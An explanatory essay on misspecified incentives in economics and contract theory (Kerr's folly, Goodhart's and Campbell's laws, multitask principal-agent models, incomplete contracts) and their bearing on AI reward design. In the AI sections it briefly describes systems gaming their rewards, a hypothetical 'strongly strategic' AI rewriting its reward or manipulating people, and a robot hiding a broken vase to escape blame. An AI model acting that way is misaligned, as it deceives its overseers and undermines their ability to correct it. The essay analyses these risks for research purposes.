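# Misspecified incentives in economics and contract theory, and what they imply for AI

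## Kerr's folly, Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

A misspecified incentive is a reward that depends on something other than what the person offering it wants. For example, a school system that wants children to learn may pay teachers for test scores, and a police force that wants less crime may promote officers for the share of cases they close. Economists, management scholars and lawyers have studied such arrangements, chiefly since the 1970s. People now cite their results in arguments about artificial intelligence, because designers train many AI systems on a numerical reward, and some of those systems find ways to score well without doing the job. Whether the older results show a fundamental obstacle for highly capable AI depends on three claims, and a case that supports one may not support the others: that rewards always omit part of what people want, that the omission does serious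 damage, and that the damage grows as whoever earns the reward becomes more capable.

### Paying for the wrong thing

The management scholar Steven Kerr first published *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* in 1975. It became a standard text on incentive systems that reward one kind of behaviour while the people who run them hope for another. The article describes the health claims division of a large American insurance company (Kerr, 1995).

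The firm wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately, and it measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint from policyholders. In economics, the firm is the principal, the party that wants something done and sets the reward. The claims worker is the agent, who does the work and responds to the reward. The true objective is everything the principal values in the result, whether or not anyone measures it. Here that includes correct and prompt payments, and presumably decent treatment of the sick. The count of complaints is the performance measure, or proxy, the observable quantity on which the reward depends.

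Complaints were a biased measure of payment errors, because policyholders who got too little wrote angry letters and those who got too much usually kept quiet. A physician's statement often didn't make clear which of two procedures, with different benefits, the patient had undergone. Writing back to ask would have lowered the percentage of claims paid within two days, which the firm also measured. New staff soon learned the informal rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!"

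Under the company's pay scale, an "outstanding" worker got an annual raise of 5 percent, but no section could have more than two such workers. Nearly everyone else got 4 percent. A worker guilty of negligence that might have led to dismissal at many other companies got 3 percent. Performance could therefore move a raise only one percentage point above or below the usual 4 percent. Economists call how much the reward changes with the performance measure the strength of incentives. Here the incentives were so weak that, by Kerr's account, many employees hardly cared about the difference.

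But a worker who was absent or late three times within six months lost the entire rise. Kerr concludes that the firm hoped for performance, rewarded attendance and got attendance. His own details suggest that it did not fully get attendance either. The firm counted occasions rather than days, so a ten-day absence counted the same as a two-day one, and a worker close to a third absence had a reason to stay at home ill until the first was more than six months old. Employees with 20 years' service could do this on 90 percent of salary, tax-free.

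Kerr tentatively suggests four causes. Managers like simple "objective" numbers, which may work in predictable jobs but elsewhere tend to replace the goal. They also give too much weight to visible behaviour, such as a professor's publications, which a university can count far more easily than it can judge teaching. The third cause is hypocrisy, since the people who set a reward may be getting what they privately want. Kerr's example is judges who campaign as tough on crime with money largely from defence lawyers. The fourth is that fairness sometimes takes priority over efficiency. Fixed tours of duty in Vietnam spread the danger across more American soldiers. But because these soldiers went home whether or not the war was won, Kerr thinks they had less reason to obey dangerous orders than soldiers in the Second World War, who went home when it was over.

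Hypocrisy and fairness are not measurement problems, and a principal who really wanted the efficient result could remove both. So the article gives only weak support to the claim that rewards must miss their target. Kerr thinks most of these systems can be fixed. He tells managers to find out what their firms currently reward, which he expects will surprise them, and then to change it.

His evidence also has a gap. In Broward County, Florida, a court-appointed psychiatrist earned $325 for finding an elderly or disabled person incapacitated and $125 for finding the same person competent. A court-appointed lawyer earned $325 for losing the client's case and $175 for winning it. Of 598 proceedings that began and ended in 1993, 570, or about 95 percent, ended in a finding of incapacity. Kerr asks whether the reader is surprised, but he does not give the rate in a county that pays the same fee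 either way. If families and officials mostly start these proceedings when the incapacity is obvious, 95 percent could be normal. The fee schedule looks indefensible regardless, but the figure cannot show how the fees affected the verdicts. Kerr was relaxed about such gaps. He calls data "the great academic cure-all" and recalls adding a table of it to the 1975 version as a concession to reviewers who disliked the paper's tone.

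Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, objected to the word "folly". They argue that organisations often have to serve contradictory goals, and that an inconsistent reward can then be sensible. Police officers' official business is fighting crime, but they also do much that resembles social work, and rewarding only the crime-fighting would harm both the force and the public. A government cleaning up Eastern Europe's environment might have to support a badly polluting factory for a while. In firms with a matrix structure, where an employee answers to both a product manager and the head of a specialist department, nobody can make the two sets of demands fully consistent.

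Boettger and Greer's remedy is to teach people to handle conflicting demands, instead of expecting the organisation to remove the conflict. They are more pessimistic than Kerr, since on their view no reward could capture everything the organisation wants. Their remedy also relies on the agents, because rewarding A while hoping for B is harmless only while the agents care about B for reasons of their own. Kerr grants that patriotic soldiers and conscientious employees exist, but says that the rewarder is then "only a fortunate bystander". Boettger and Greer would answer that an organisation can produce such people through training instead of relying on luck.

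### A relationship that fails under pressure

The count of complaints was a bad measure of accuracy from the start. Charles Goodhart, a monetary economist who advised the Bank of England, was concerned with measures that work well at first. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he proposed "Goodhart's Law": "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control.

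The regularity in question linked the stock of money to the rest of the economy. A central bank cannot set inflation directly. But if the money people hold moves predictably with incomes, prices and interest rates, the bank can steer by money instead. Economists at the Bank of England had fitted equations of roughly this form, with the variables in logarithms:

d = a₀ + a₁y + a₂p + a₃r

Here d is the amount of money people want to hold, y is real income, p is the price level and r is a term for interest rates. Each quarter, actual holdings move a fixed share of the way toward d. In 1972 one of these economists judged such equations accurate enough to be a useful guide for policy.

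Two years later Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, tested these relationships by fitting them to data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and forecasting the next ten quarters. If the relationships had still held, about 95 percent of the forecasts should have been within two standard errors of the actual values. For M3, a broad measure of money that includes interest-bearing deposits, the equation underpredicted growth in nine of the ten quarters, and by more than two standard errors in eight of them.

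The coefficients described only how companies, households and banks behaved under the rules of the 1960s. In September 1971, a reform called Competition and Credit Control abolished ceilings on bank lending and ended the big banks' agreements on interest rates. Banks began to compete for large deposits and to issue certificates of deposit, which pay interest for a fixed term. This made M3 more attractive, and people held more of it than the old equation predicted. When Hacche added the interest rate on certificates of deposit to the equation, it explained the later M3 figures better. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of the 1975 paper, Goodhart (1984) called the experience of running the new system "troublesome and at times unhappy".

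Decades later, Goodhart wrote a short reference entry, *Goodhart's law*, in which he called the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He now saw in it the core of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships estimated under the old policy become misleading. He also described a mechanism that most retellings leave out, in which authorities that have set a target want to report success and may ignore it when they notice the people they regulate manipulating the result.

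The British history fits the popular reading of the law poorly. In *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* (2010), Hotson, who worked at the Bank for most of that period, writes that the government first published a monetary target in July 1976, the year after Goodhart stated the law in Sydney. The M3 equation had already failed by then, so the cause was a change in banking rules, not an effort to hit a published target. Goodhart's entry also says that each country, including Britain, chose the kind of money with the most stable record and found that the chosen kind broke down worst. Hotson denies this for Britain, where he says officials knew from the start that they had no usable equation for M3. The wider pattern may also have a simpler explanation. If officials pick the tightest of several past relationships, some of that tightness will be luck, so the relationship will tend to be looser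 afterwards even if nobody changes behaviour.

None of this refutes the general point. Radix UK's *Big data* reports that Goodhart told an interviewer this one line is better known than perhaps hundreds of his serious articles. The version most people quote is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997, following Keith Hoskin's work of the year before, that "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is broader because it covers any number that people have a reason to pursue, whereas Goodhart spoke of a statistical relationship between two quantities, which can fail because conditions change.

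### Corrupting the number and corrupting the work

The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar idea through his work on evaluating social programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) proposed two "pessimistic laws": the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely the indicator is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

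Police clearance rates, the proportion of crimes that a force solves, show the difference between corrupting a measure and corrupting the process it monitors. Drawing on fieldwork by Jerome Skolnick, Campbell reports that officers under pressure to raise the rate failed to record some complaints, or held them back until they had solved the crime. This made the rate inaccurate, though an honest audit could repair the records. The pressure also affected plea bargaining. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, since each confession improved the clearance rate, and Skolnick believed that in many cases the burglar had not committed them. These deals meant that the justice system was handing out the wrong punishments, which an audit of the records would not correct.

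Targets can also distort work even when the reported figures are accurate. Soviet nail factories with a production goal set by weight made the largest nails, and those with a goal set by number made the smallest. In an American employment office, supervisors rated staff by the number of people they placed in jobs, so staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help.

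Campbell rightly calls his evidence "predominantly anecdotal". His best comparison comes from Chicago, where people trusted the census but not the vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had hardly any. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had always depended on votes, while politicians had made little use of the census until recently. The comparison supports the claim that people corrupt a measure more when it is used more and the stakes are higher. It doesn't show whether cleverer agents do more damage, because it doesn't compare agents of different ability.

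Campbell himself gives an exception to the link between stakes and distortion. He names the cost-of-living index among the statistics that already carry weight in public decisions, but later lists it among those that seem "relatively immune to distortion". This is plausibly because the people who gain or lose by the index do not compile it, whereas police officers fill in their own crime reports. Campbell wanted researchers to study how such indicators are protected from distortion, and governments to make outside scrutiny permanent. In one Seattle contract for teaching services, for example, the teachers' union had acted as watchdog.

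He was less sure about using several indicators at once. Like many commentators, he assumed this would ease the problem even if each indicator was imperfect, but he noted that V. F. Ridgway, who had written about the harmful effects of performance measures in 1956, doubted it. Kerr's claims office gives some reason to side with Ridgway. The count of complaints already encouraged staff to overpay doubtful claims, and a second measure, the two-day standard for payment, discouraged them from checking those claims.

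### The Texarkana contracts

Campbell's clearest case is an experiment in Texarkana's schools, where private contractors used teaching machines and individual instruction to give extra lessons to children who had fallen behind. The contractors' pay depended on how much each pupil's score rose on an achievement test. An outside evaluator discovered that they were teaching the answers to specific questions from the final test. The contractors replied that they had achieved the agreed goal, which was a higher score on that test.

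Kerr's account puts the fault in the contract and suggests writing a different one. The schools hoped for education but paid for points on a single examination, and the contractors said essentially this in their defence.

Because of Goodhart's law, choosing the test more carefully might not have helped the schools. Campbell thought achievement tests may well be good indicators of what pupils know when teachers aim at general competence. A designer who picked the test with the best record would have relied on data from classrooms where nobody's pay depended on the score. Paying for scores meant that teachers no longer aimed at general competence, which was what had made the scores informative.

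Campbell's second law concerns the lessons. Discarding the inflated scores would have corrected the record, but the children would still have spent their extra teaching time learning answers to particular questions.

The outside evaluator could catch that because the questions matched. Campbell mentions a harder case, which people were still debating when he wrote, in which contractors drill pupils on similar questions from other tests. Nobody leaks or falsifies anything, and the pupils may learn something useful. The harm depends on what the contractors would otherwise have taught and how far the pay draws their effort away from the parts of education that no test covers.

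## Why paying for measured work can harm unmeasured work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out when a bonus for one part of a job does more harm than good. They wanted to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages, even when they can measure results well. Earlier models implied that these employers should pay for results. Those models gave the agent a single task, and the main drawback of a bonus was that it made pay depend partly on luck, which most workers dislike. Holmstrom and Milgrom argued that most jobs contain several tasks, so a bonus for one also changes how much effort workers put into the others. Their main example is a teacher who can spend time on basic skills, which standardised tests cover, or on curiosity and creative thinking, which they don't.

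### The best bonus when only one task is measured

The agent puts effort t₁ into the measured task and t₂ into the unmeasured task. The principal's benefit B and the agent's private cost C both depend on the two efforts. The principal cannot see effort, only a score equal to t₁ plus random error. Economists would say that only the measured task is contractible, meaning observable and verifiable enough for a reward to depend on it. The principal pays the agent a fixed sum plus a bonus, a, for each point of the score.

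A subscript 1 or 2 stands for the effect of a little more effort on that task, so C₁ is the cost to the agent of slightly more work on task 1. The agent chooses first, working on task 1 until C₁ equals a, and on task 2, which earns nothing extra, until C₂ equals zero. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly C₁ and C₂ rise as the agent does more of the same task, and C₁₂ is how quickly C₂ rises as the agent does more of task 1. If work on one task makes the other more tiring, each extra unit of t₁ leads the agent to cut t₂ by C₁₂/C₂₂.

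The principal then looks for the bonus with the largest total surplus, which is the benefit minus the agent's cost and minus a charge for the risk the agent bears. (The fixed sum only divides the surplus between them.) One more unit of t₁ brings in B₁, loses B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ through the neglect of task 2, and costs the agent a. The best bonus balances that net gain against the added risk:

a = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r s²(C₁₁ − (C₁₂)²/C₂₂))

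The numerator is the value of work on task 1 minus the value of the work it displaces. In the denominator, s² is the variance of the measurement error, r is the agent's dislike of risk, and the last bracket is how much the bonus must rise to get one more unit of t₁. The bonus should be weaker when the measure is noisy, the agent is cautious or the agent barely responds to money. If the measure is perfect, s² is zero and the denominator is 1, but the numerator doesn't change.

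Suppose the agent's cost is (t₁² + t₂²)/2 + t₁t₂/2 − (t₁ + t₂). The last term means that the agent likes doing some amount of work, so the cost is negative at first. Suppose also that the benefit is t₁ + 2t₂, so the unmeasured task is worth twice as much as the measured one, and that the score contains no error.

| Bonus | Effort on task 1 | Effort on task 2 | Benefit | Agent's cost | Total surplus |
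|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 | −0.67 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| First best | 0.67 | 2.67 | 6 | 1.33 | 4.67 |

The best bonus is zero, although the principal values task 1 and can measure it perfectly. Each extra unit of t₁ displaces half a unit of t₂, which is worth just as much, so the benefit stays at 2 whatever the bonus. A larger bonus only makes the agent work harder for the same benefit. The bottom row shows the first best, the outcome if the principal could contract at no cost on everything they value. Even with the best bonus, the surplus is 2 below the first best, because the principal can't measure task 2 and so can't pay for it. Paying a bonus of 1 for task 1 loses another 0.67.

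Small changes to the example can reverse its lesson. If the agent has no liking for work, it puts no effort into task 2 at any bonus, so the bonus displaces nothing and the best bonus is 1. If the tasks help each other, so that the term t₁t₂/2 is subtracted instead of added, the best bonus is 2, which is more than task 1 is worth in itself. But if the tasks still compete and task 2 is worth 3 instead of 2, the best bonus is negative, and the principal should penalise good scores.

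### The home contractor on a fixed wage

Holmstrom and Milgrom's Proposition 1 is an extreme case. A homeowner wants a contractor to finish on time, which is easy to check, and to be courteous and attentive to detail, which is hard to check. The contractor has no preference about how to divide hours between the two and is willing to work some hours without a bonus. A job done with no care is worth nothing to the owner. The best contract then pays a fixed sum with no reward for punctuality, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

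Under a fixed sum, the contractor works the number of hours he finds comfortable and doesn't mind how they are divided between speed and care, so the owner can ask for the best division and get it. If the owner adds even a small bonus for punctuality, only the hours spent on speed earn more, so the contractor spends every hour on speed and the job becomes worthless. A penalty for punctuality is no better, because the contractor would then spend every hour on care, which the owner could have asked for under the fixed sum.

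The argument needs all three premises. If the two kinds of work didn't compete for the same hours, a bonus for speed wouldn't reduce care. If a careless job still had some value, the extra speed might be worth the loss. And if the contractor did nothing without a bonus, the fixed sum would buy nothing. The first premise is also stronger here than in the earlier example, where effort shifted gradually. It implies that the contractor would abandon all care for the first dollar of bonus, which few real workers would do.

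Holmstrom and Milgrom note that rewards for finishing on time or penalties for finishing late are common in commercial construction but surprisingly rare in home remodelling, where delays can be just as disruptive. They attribute this to commercial work being more standardised, which lets buyers specify and monitor quality. They acknowledge in a footnote that another plausible explanation is that homeowners keep changing the design, which would void the deadline.

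### Changing the job instead of the pay

The principal can also change which tasks each agent has, for example by splitting competing tasks between agents. In a model with two identical workers and many small tasks, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that one worker should get all the tasks that are easy to measure and the other all the hard ones. The principal can then give the first worker strong bonuses without drawing effort away from the hard-to-measure tasks. A school could in principle have different teachers for basic skills and for higher-level thinking. But speed and care on the same item can't be split between workers, and Holmstrom and Milgrom say that their model "caricatures" the way firms put jobs together.

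An employer can also forbid the competing activity. A salesperson on commission loses money by making personal calls, so the employer can be lenient about them. An office worker on a fixed wage loses no pay by making them, so the employer can use a ban to discourage them instead. Holmstrom and Milgrom see the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to poor measurement. The employer may do better to ban a fairly valuable activity than a less valuable one if the first would take up too much of the worker's time.

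The third option is to change who owns the equipment or the business. When current output is measurable but the condition of the asset is not, an employee with a strong output bonus would neglect the asset, so the firm should pay a fixed wage. An agent who owns the asset is instead tempted to be too careful with it, and a strong output bonus corrects that. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King, which at the time owned about 30 percent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 percent of sales and kept the remainder, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive. But an owner bears the risk of the asset losing value, so this option suits agents who can tolerate risk and assets whose value is fairly steady.

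### A precise measure can still mislead

In 1992 the economist George Baker showed that paying for a measured result can distort work even when the measure contains no noise and the agent is indifferent to risk. In Baker's model the agent knows things the principal doesn't, such as when extra effort would be most useful. Effort raises the measure more than it raises the true objective in some situations, and less in others. The agent therefore works hardest when effort raises the measure most, and the principal does better with a weaker bonus than the one-task theory implies.

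Baker later simplified the idea, and *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) adapted that version to schools. A teacher divides time between good teaching, t₁, and coaching for the exam, t₂. Leaving out chance, pupils learn f₁t₁ + f₂t₂ and score g₁t₁ + g₂t₂ on the test. The pairs (f₁, f₂) and (g₁, g₂) can be drawn as two arrows with an angle θ between them. If the teacher's cost of effort is (t₁² + t₂²)/2, a bonus of b per point leads the teacher to choose t₁ = bg₁ and t₂ = bg₂. A larger bonus scales both efforts by the same factor, so their direction is always that of (g₁, g₂).

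The first-best surplus is (f₁² + f₂²)/2. The best bonus achieves a surplus of (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂)²/(2(g₁² + g₂²)), which is cos²θ times the first-best surplus. If the principal values both tasks equally and the measure covers only one, θ is 45 degrees and the best bonus achieves half of the first-best surplus. At 60 degrees, it achieves a quarter.

The principal gets even that quarter only by keeping the bonus low. If the measure is scaled so that the two arrows have the same length, the best bonus at 60 degrees is half a unit of pay per point. A principal who pays a full unit per point, as if the score were the true objective, gets no surplus, and at wider angles the arrangement makes a loss.

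With this cost function, the agent does nothing without a bonus, so a well-chosen bonus is never worse than none. The cos²θ result therefore shows how much a misaligned reward can achieve. Holmstrom and Milgrom get a bonus of zero because, in their model, agents do good work even without a bonus, and a reward can displace that work.

### Factories and classrooms

Factory work in China closely matches the theory. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) studied 126 workers who made GPS devices, alarms and clocks for five firms in Fujian province. During some periods, the workers could earn a bonus for quantity worth about 40 percent of their base pay. The firms inspected quality only lightly and couldn't trace a fault to the person responsible. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every item and recorded who had made it.

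Output rose by 16.2 percent under the bonus, and the defect rate rose by 72.4 percent. The defect figure is a relative increase, so a rate of 1 in 100 would rise to about 1.7 in 100. Almost all of the effect came from workers whose base pay was a flat hourly wage. Their output rose by 29.0 percent and their defect rate by 97.0 percent. Workers already on piece rates produced only 3.7 percent more, with no significant rise in defects. In the journal version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) likewise find a significant trade-off only among the flat-wage workers.

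This is less reassuring about piece rates than it may look. In the researchers' model, workers on piece rates already put more effort into quantity and less into quality before any bonus is offered, so their quality has less room to fall. The two kinds of base pay were also used in different factories, and the experiment did not assign them at random.

Many earlier studies had found little or no sign of this trade-off. Hong and colleagues think this is largely because the employers could see the unrewarded work, and workers who expect to keep their jobs don't neglect it. In a study of windshield installers on piece rates, for example, the workers had to replace defective windshields at their own expense. In an earlier experiment in one of the same Chinese factories, managers could observe the quality of the work, and a bonus for quantity did not reduce it. When an economics journal paid its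 referees to submit reports on time, the reports came faster, and the recommendations to the editor, who knew the referees' names, were as good as before. The anonymous reports to authors got slightly shorter, though.

Schools are a harder test, because so much of what they are for never appears in a score. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) followed 100 Kenyan primary schools, of which 50, chosen at random, could win prizes for their teachers over two years. The prizes were goods such as suits and tea sets, worth 21 to 43 percent of a month's salary. They depended on the school's average result in district exams, and any pupil who missed the exam counted as a very low score. By the second year the prize schools were 0.22 standard deviations ahead on the reward formula. (A gain of 0.1 takes a typical pupil from the 50th percentile to the 54th.)

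About two-thirds of that came from getting more of the enrolled pupils to sit the exam. On separate exams that didn't count towards the prizes, the second-year effect was close to zero, although the estimates are too imprecise to show that it differed from the effect on the rewarded exams. Headmasters reported more exam-preparation sessions. Teachers still missed about a fifth of school days and set no more homework, and just as many pupils dropped out.

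The Kenyan teachers focused on what the formula rewarded, much as Campbell's contractors did in Texarkana, but Glewwe and colleagues found no harm to the broader outcomes they measured. This is probably because the coaching did not have to replace teaching. Besides the absences, the researchers noticed many teachers drinking tea in the staff room during lessons. When agents have that much idle time, they can use it for extra work on the rewarded task, and C₁₂ may be close to zero.

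Muralidharan and Sundararaman found a better result in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. They randomly assigned 100 rural government schools each to individual bonuses, group bonuses and no bonuses. A teacher earned 500 rupees for each percentage point that pupils' average score in maths and language improved beyond a threshold, which was 5 points in the first year. The average bonus was around 3 percent of annual pay. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored higher than pupils in the schools without bonuses, by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in language. They also scored 0.11 higher in science and 0.18 higher in social studies, which didn't count towards the bonuses.

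The researchers had reasons to expect this. Other research had found that a quarter of Indian primary teachers were absent on any given day and fewer than half were teaching, so there was little good work for a bonus to displace. They also argued that in a school system built around exams, preparing for the exam may be close to good teaching, which would make the angle in the model small.

Gains in maths and language also spilled over into the other two subjects. Among pupils with the same gains in maths and language, those in bonus schools did almost no better in the other two. Children who read better presumably also learn more science. In the formula this is a larger B₁, since language lessons also produce some science, and it can happen even if the tasks compete for the teacher's time. In second-year science, the remaining effect of being in a bonus school was −0.05, significant only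 at the 10 percent level. That would fit a small shift of effort away from science, which the better reading more than made up for, but it could easily be chance.

Glewwe and colleagues suspected that some of the Indian gains came from test-taking skill, which would carry over from one exam to another. Muralidharan and Sundararaman's data count against this as the main explanation, because pupils gained about as much on questions they had to answer in their own words and on unfamiliar questions designed to test understanding. But the unrewarded subjects were still exam subjects, and neither experiment measured curiosity or creative thinking, which critics of test-based pay were worried about.

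The theory can explain either harm or benefit, depending on whether the tasks were substitutes or complements, so the explanation is too easy if one decides which they were after seeing the result. The Chinese and Indian studies are more convincing because they also used pre-bonus evidence on how the factories paid their workers and how often teachers were absent.

None of these experiments varied the agents' ability, so they don't directly test the claim that distortion grows with ability, but the two school studies give hints in opposite directions. The Kenyan teachers understood the formula better after the first prize-giving. Their lead on the formula then grew from 0.13 to 0.22 standard deviations, while the small positive estimate on the unrewarded exams disappeared. But those exams had also changed from multiple choice to mostly written answers. In India, the bonus raised scores more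 when teachers had more education and training. The bonus didn't reward good teaching in general, but the work it did reward was mostly useful, and these teachers seem to have used their skill to teach.

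## Incomplete contracts and misspecified reward functions

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the principal knows which tasks matter and only has trouble measuring some of them. Many principals can't list in advance everything that might matter, so better measurement alone wouldn't solve their problem. Economists and lawyers study this problem in the theory of incomplete contracts.

A complete contingent contract is an enforceable agreement that fixes the reward for every action in every state of the world. It would keep the agent's interests in line with the principal's whatever happened. An incomplete contract leaves some contingencies or actions unspecified, as nearly all real contracts do. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) describes a power plant that buys coal from the mine next door under a long contract. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain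 many impurities, so purity is hard to specify in advance. Ten years later, the impurity that matters turns out to be ash. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine and more expensive to burn, and the mine may be within its rights to supply it. The plant can ask to renegotiate, but it has no good alternative supplier, so the mine can demand a high price.

### Why contracts and rewards leave things out

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argued in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that AI designers are in much the same position as the power plant. The designer writes a reward function, which assigns a value to every action in every state. Reward misspecification is a difference between this function and the true objective. The table lists their reasons why contracts are incomplete and the AI counterparts, with Hart's coal contract extended to illustrate each reason.

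| Reason for the gap | In the coal contract | In AI reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every case | Nobody foresees that ash will matter | The designer overlooks side effects |
| Thinking and drafting are costly | The lawyers stop before listing every impurity | The designer stops before coding every contingency |
| Nobody can describe or verify the fact at reasonable cost | A court can't tell how carefully the mine sorted the coal | No known method can make a system learn the reward |
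| The parties plan to renegotiate | They leave later prices open | The designer plans to revise the reward |
| The parties rely on a third party | A judge will decide what "pure" meant | A third party will complete the reward |
| Someone gains from silence | The mine knows its next seam is full of ash | The designer hides data from the system to improve its learning, or the system hides information to protect its reward |

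The last row is the weakest match, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge, because designers don't bargain with machines over the reward. The rows on renegotiation and third parties describe sensible choices, not failures. A designer who expects to learn more next year may be right to leave a gap in the reward function today, if the system doesn't do much harm in the meantime.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that reward misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They accept that some of it is simply bad design, but find those cases less interesting. They argue that designers should look for the best reward function they can write given that it will be wrong somewhere, just as economists look for the best incomplete contract. The shorter conference version, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), omits the sentence quoted above but still describes reward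 functions as often "unavoidably" misspecified.

This claim covers whether gaps exist, but not how much harm they do. A box-carrying robot with no penalty for breaking things has a misspecified reward even in an empty room, where it does no harm. The reasons in the table also differ in strength. A designer can spend more on drafting, and an unsolved learning problem may get solved, but it is much harder to see how anyone could anticipate everything.

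### Selling the firm and weakening the reward

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw two lessons for weakly strategic AI, their term for any system whose stated reward differs from what people want, so that it may benefit itself at people's expense. They are more tentative about strongly strategic AI, which would go further and rewrite its reward function, alter its hardware or manipulate people. They suggest that designers might have to "buy out" such a system before it accepted a new reward, as a firm pays a contractor to give up an old contract.

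The lesson known as "selling the firm to the agent" comes from a standard result. Suppose only the manager knows what a project will cost. If the manager doesn't mind risk and has enough money, the owner can sell the project to the manager for a fixed sum. The manager then keeps all the returns and bears all the costs, and so has every reason to make the most productive choice.

An AI system could be rewarded for the wider results of its work. A system that tags photographs for a social network might also earn reward for the network's size, its advertising revenue, its recruitment of staff and the absence of bad publicity. Google's software once tagged black people as gorillas, which probably hurt the company on all of these measures, although none of them is specifically about race or tagging.

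The sale works for a project's owner because the owner wanted money and gets it up front. Advertising revenue and network size are only proxies for what users and the public want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recognise that a full sale would mean giving the robot the true human utility function, which is the original problem. A wider proxy may still be better than a narrow one, but a single tag hardly affects a company's revenue, so the system would get a very weak signal about which tags were wrong.

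Hart's theory also gives reasons not to sell. He defines ownership as the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open, and argues that this right should go to the party whose uncontracted decisions matter more. A private prison company can save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards, because its contract with the government doesn't fully cover staff quality. A government that owns the prison can forbid this. Hart and two co-authors concluded that the case for private maximum-security prisons is weak, because preventing violence matters most there. By the same reasoning, a designer whose reward function omits something vital should keep the right to overrule the AI system, and tying the reward to revenue does not secure that right.

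The other lesson, as in the multitask model, is to weaken the reward for whatever is easy to measure. A designer can reward a self-driving car fairly reliably for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but has trouble rewarding it for accommodating other drivers. A strong reward for arriving quickly could outweigh the unreliable reward for cooperation, so the designer may do better to keep it weaker than accurate measurement alone would justify.

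This advice concerns the balance between the parts of a reward. Halving the whole reward changes nothing for a system that only maximises it, because the same behaviour still scores highest. The designer also cannot always copy the homeowner who paid a contractor a fixed sum, because a system that has learned only from its reward has not learned to do careful work without a reward.

### The robot and the vase

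Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think the most useful lesson comes from contract law. They use an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei and colleagues. A robot learns to carry boxes across a room with no obstacles and earns reward for each box. After deployment, somebody puts a vase of water in its path. The reward doesn't account for vases, so the robot knocks it over.

Now suppose the owner hires a person on the same terms, with a payment for each box and no mention of vases. She walks around the vase because she knows that if she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose the job or get a bad reputation, and would probably feel guilty or incompetent. Courts and customs also add implied terms to her contract, which bind her although nobody wrote them down. These terms protect her too, since no reasonable person would expect her to finish the job if the owner locked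 her out. Both sides can safely sign a contract full of gaps because they can predict roughly how others would fill them.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment will also need norms from outside the reward function. A robot would have to learn to work out what the people around it would condemn, whatever their norms. They consider coding in the norms of a particular community "as impossible a task as writing a complete contract", because the right action depends too much on the circumstances. The boxes a robot is moving may hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, in which case nobody cares if it breaks a vase. Or the vase may be sacred, and the patients may believe that breaking it would anger the gods and slow their recovery.

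The AI system would also have to give a community's condemnation some weight. Fines and lost friendships are hard to apply to a robot, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield look to the internal sanctions of guilt and shame. They suggest that designers subtract reward whenever the system predicts that the community would judge an action wrongful.

That prediction would be one more performance measure, and its definition matters. They sometimes describe the worker as predicting what the community *will* punish, and sometimes as imagining how an impartial spectator *would* judge her. A robot that minimised actual punishment could break the vase and hide the pieces. It would gain nothing by hiding them if it instead minimised the disapproval of a fully informed spectator, but its designers would then have to train it on judgments that no real community had made, since real communities don't see everything.

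### Whether a machine has interests to contract over

An employee has interests of her own before anyone hires her, such as resting or working on something else, and the contract pays her to put the employer's interests first. An AI system has no interests before its designer gives it a goal, so there may seem to be no conflict for a contract to settle.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise this objection themselves. They reply that the system's goal comes from the stated reward function, which may not match what the designer wants. Once training on that function has begun, the system's interests and the designer's may conflict. Developers can in theory override the system, but until they do, it works towards a goal that differs from theirs.

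The reply is good enough for their main purpose, but it has the designer creating a conflict by writing the reward badly, whereas an employer usually writes a contract to reduce a conflict that already exists. Results about what a reward leaves out therefore carry over to AI better than results about compensating someone for effort or risk. The reply also assumes that training produces a system that pursues the stated reward. Hadfield and Koh (2025) are less sure, writing in *An Economy of AI Agents* that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". If so, even a perfect reward function might not produce a system with the right goal, and contract theory has less to offer on that problem.

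### Contingencies that nobody can describe

One objection from within economics concerns the coal contract. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, showed that parties need not do worse because they can't describe future events in advance. They can write the contract in terms of gains and losses and fill in the physical details later.

In their simplest example, a buyer will need one unit of some good that nobody can describe yet. The right good will be worth a known amount, v, and any other good will be worth nothing. Under the contract, the seller describes a good when the time comes, and the buyer either accepts it for v or rejects it and pays nothing. The seller offers the right good because the buyer won't pay for any other.

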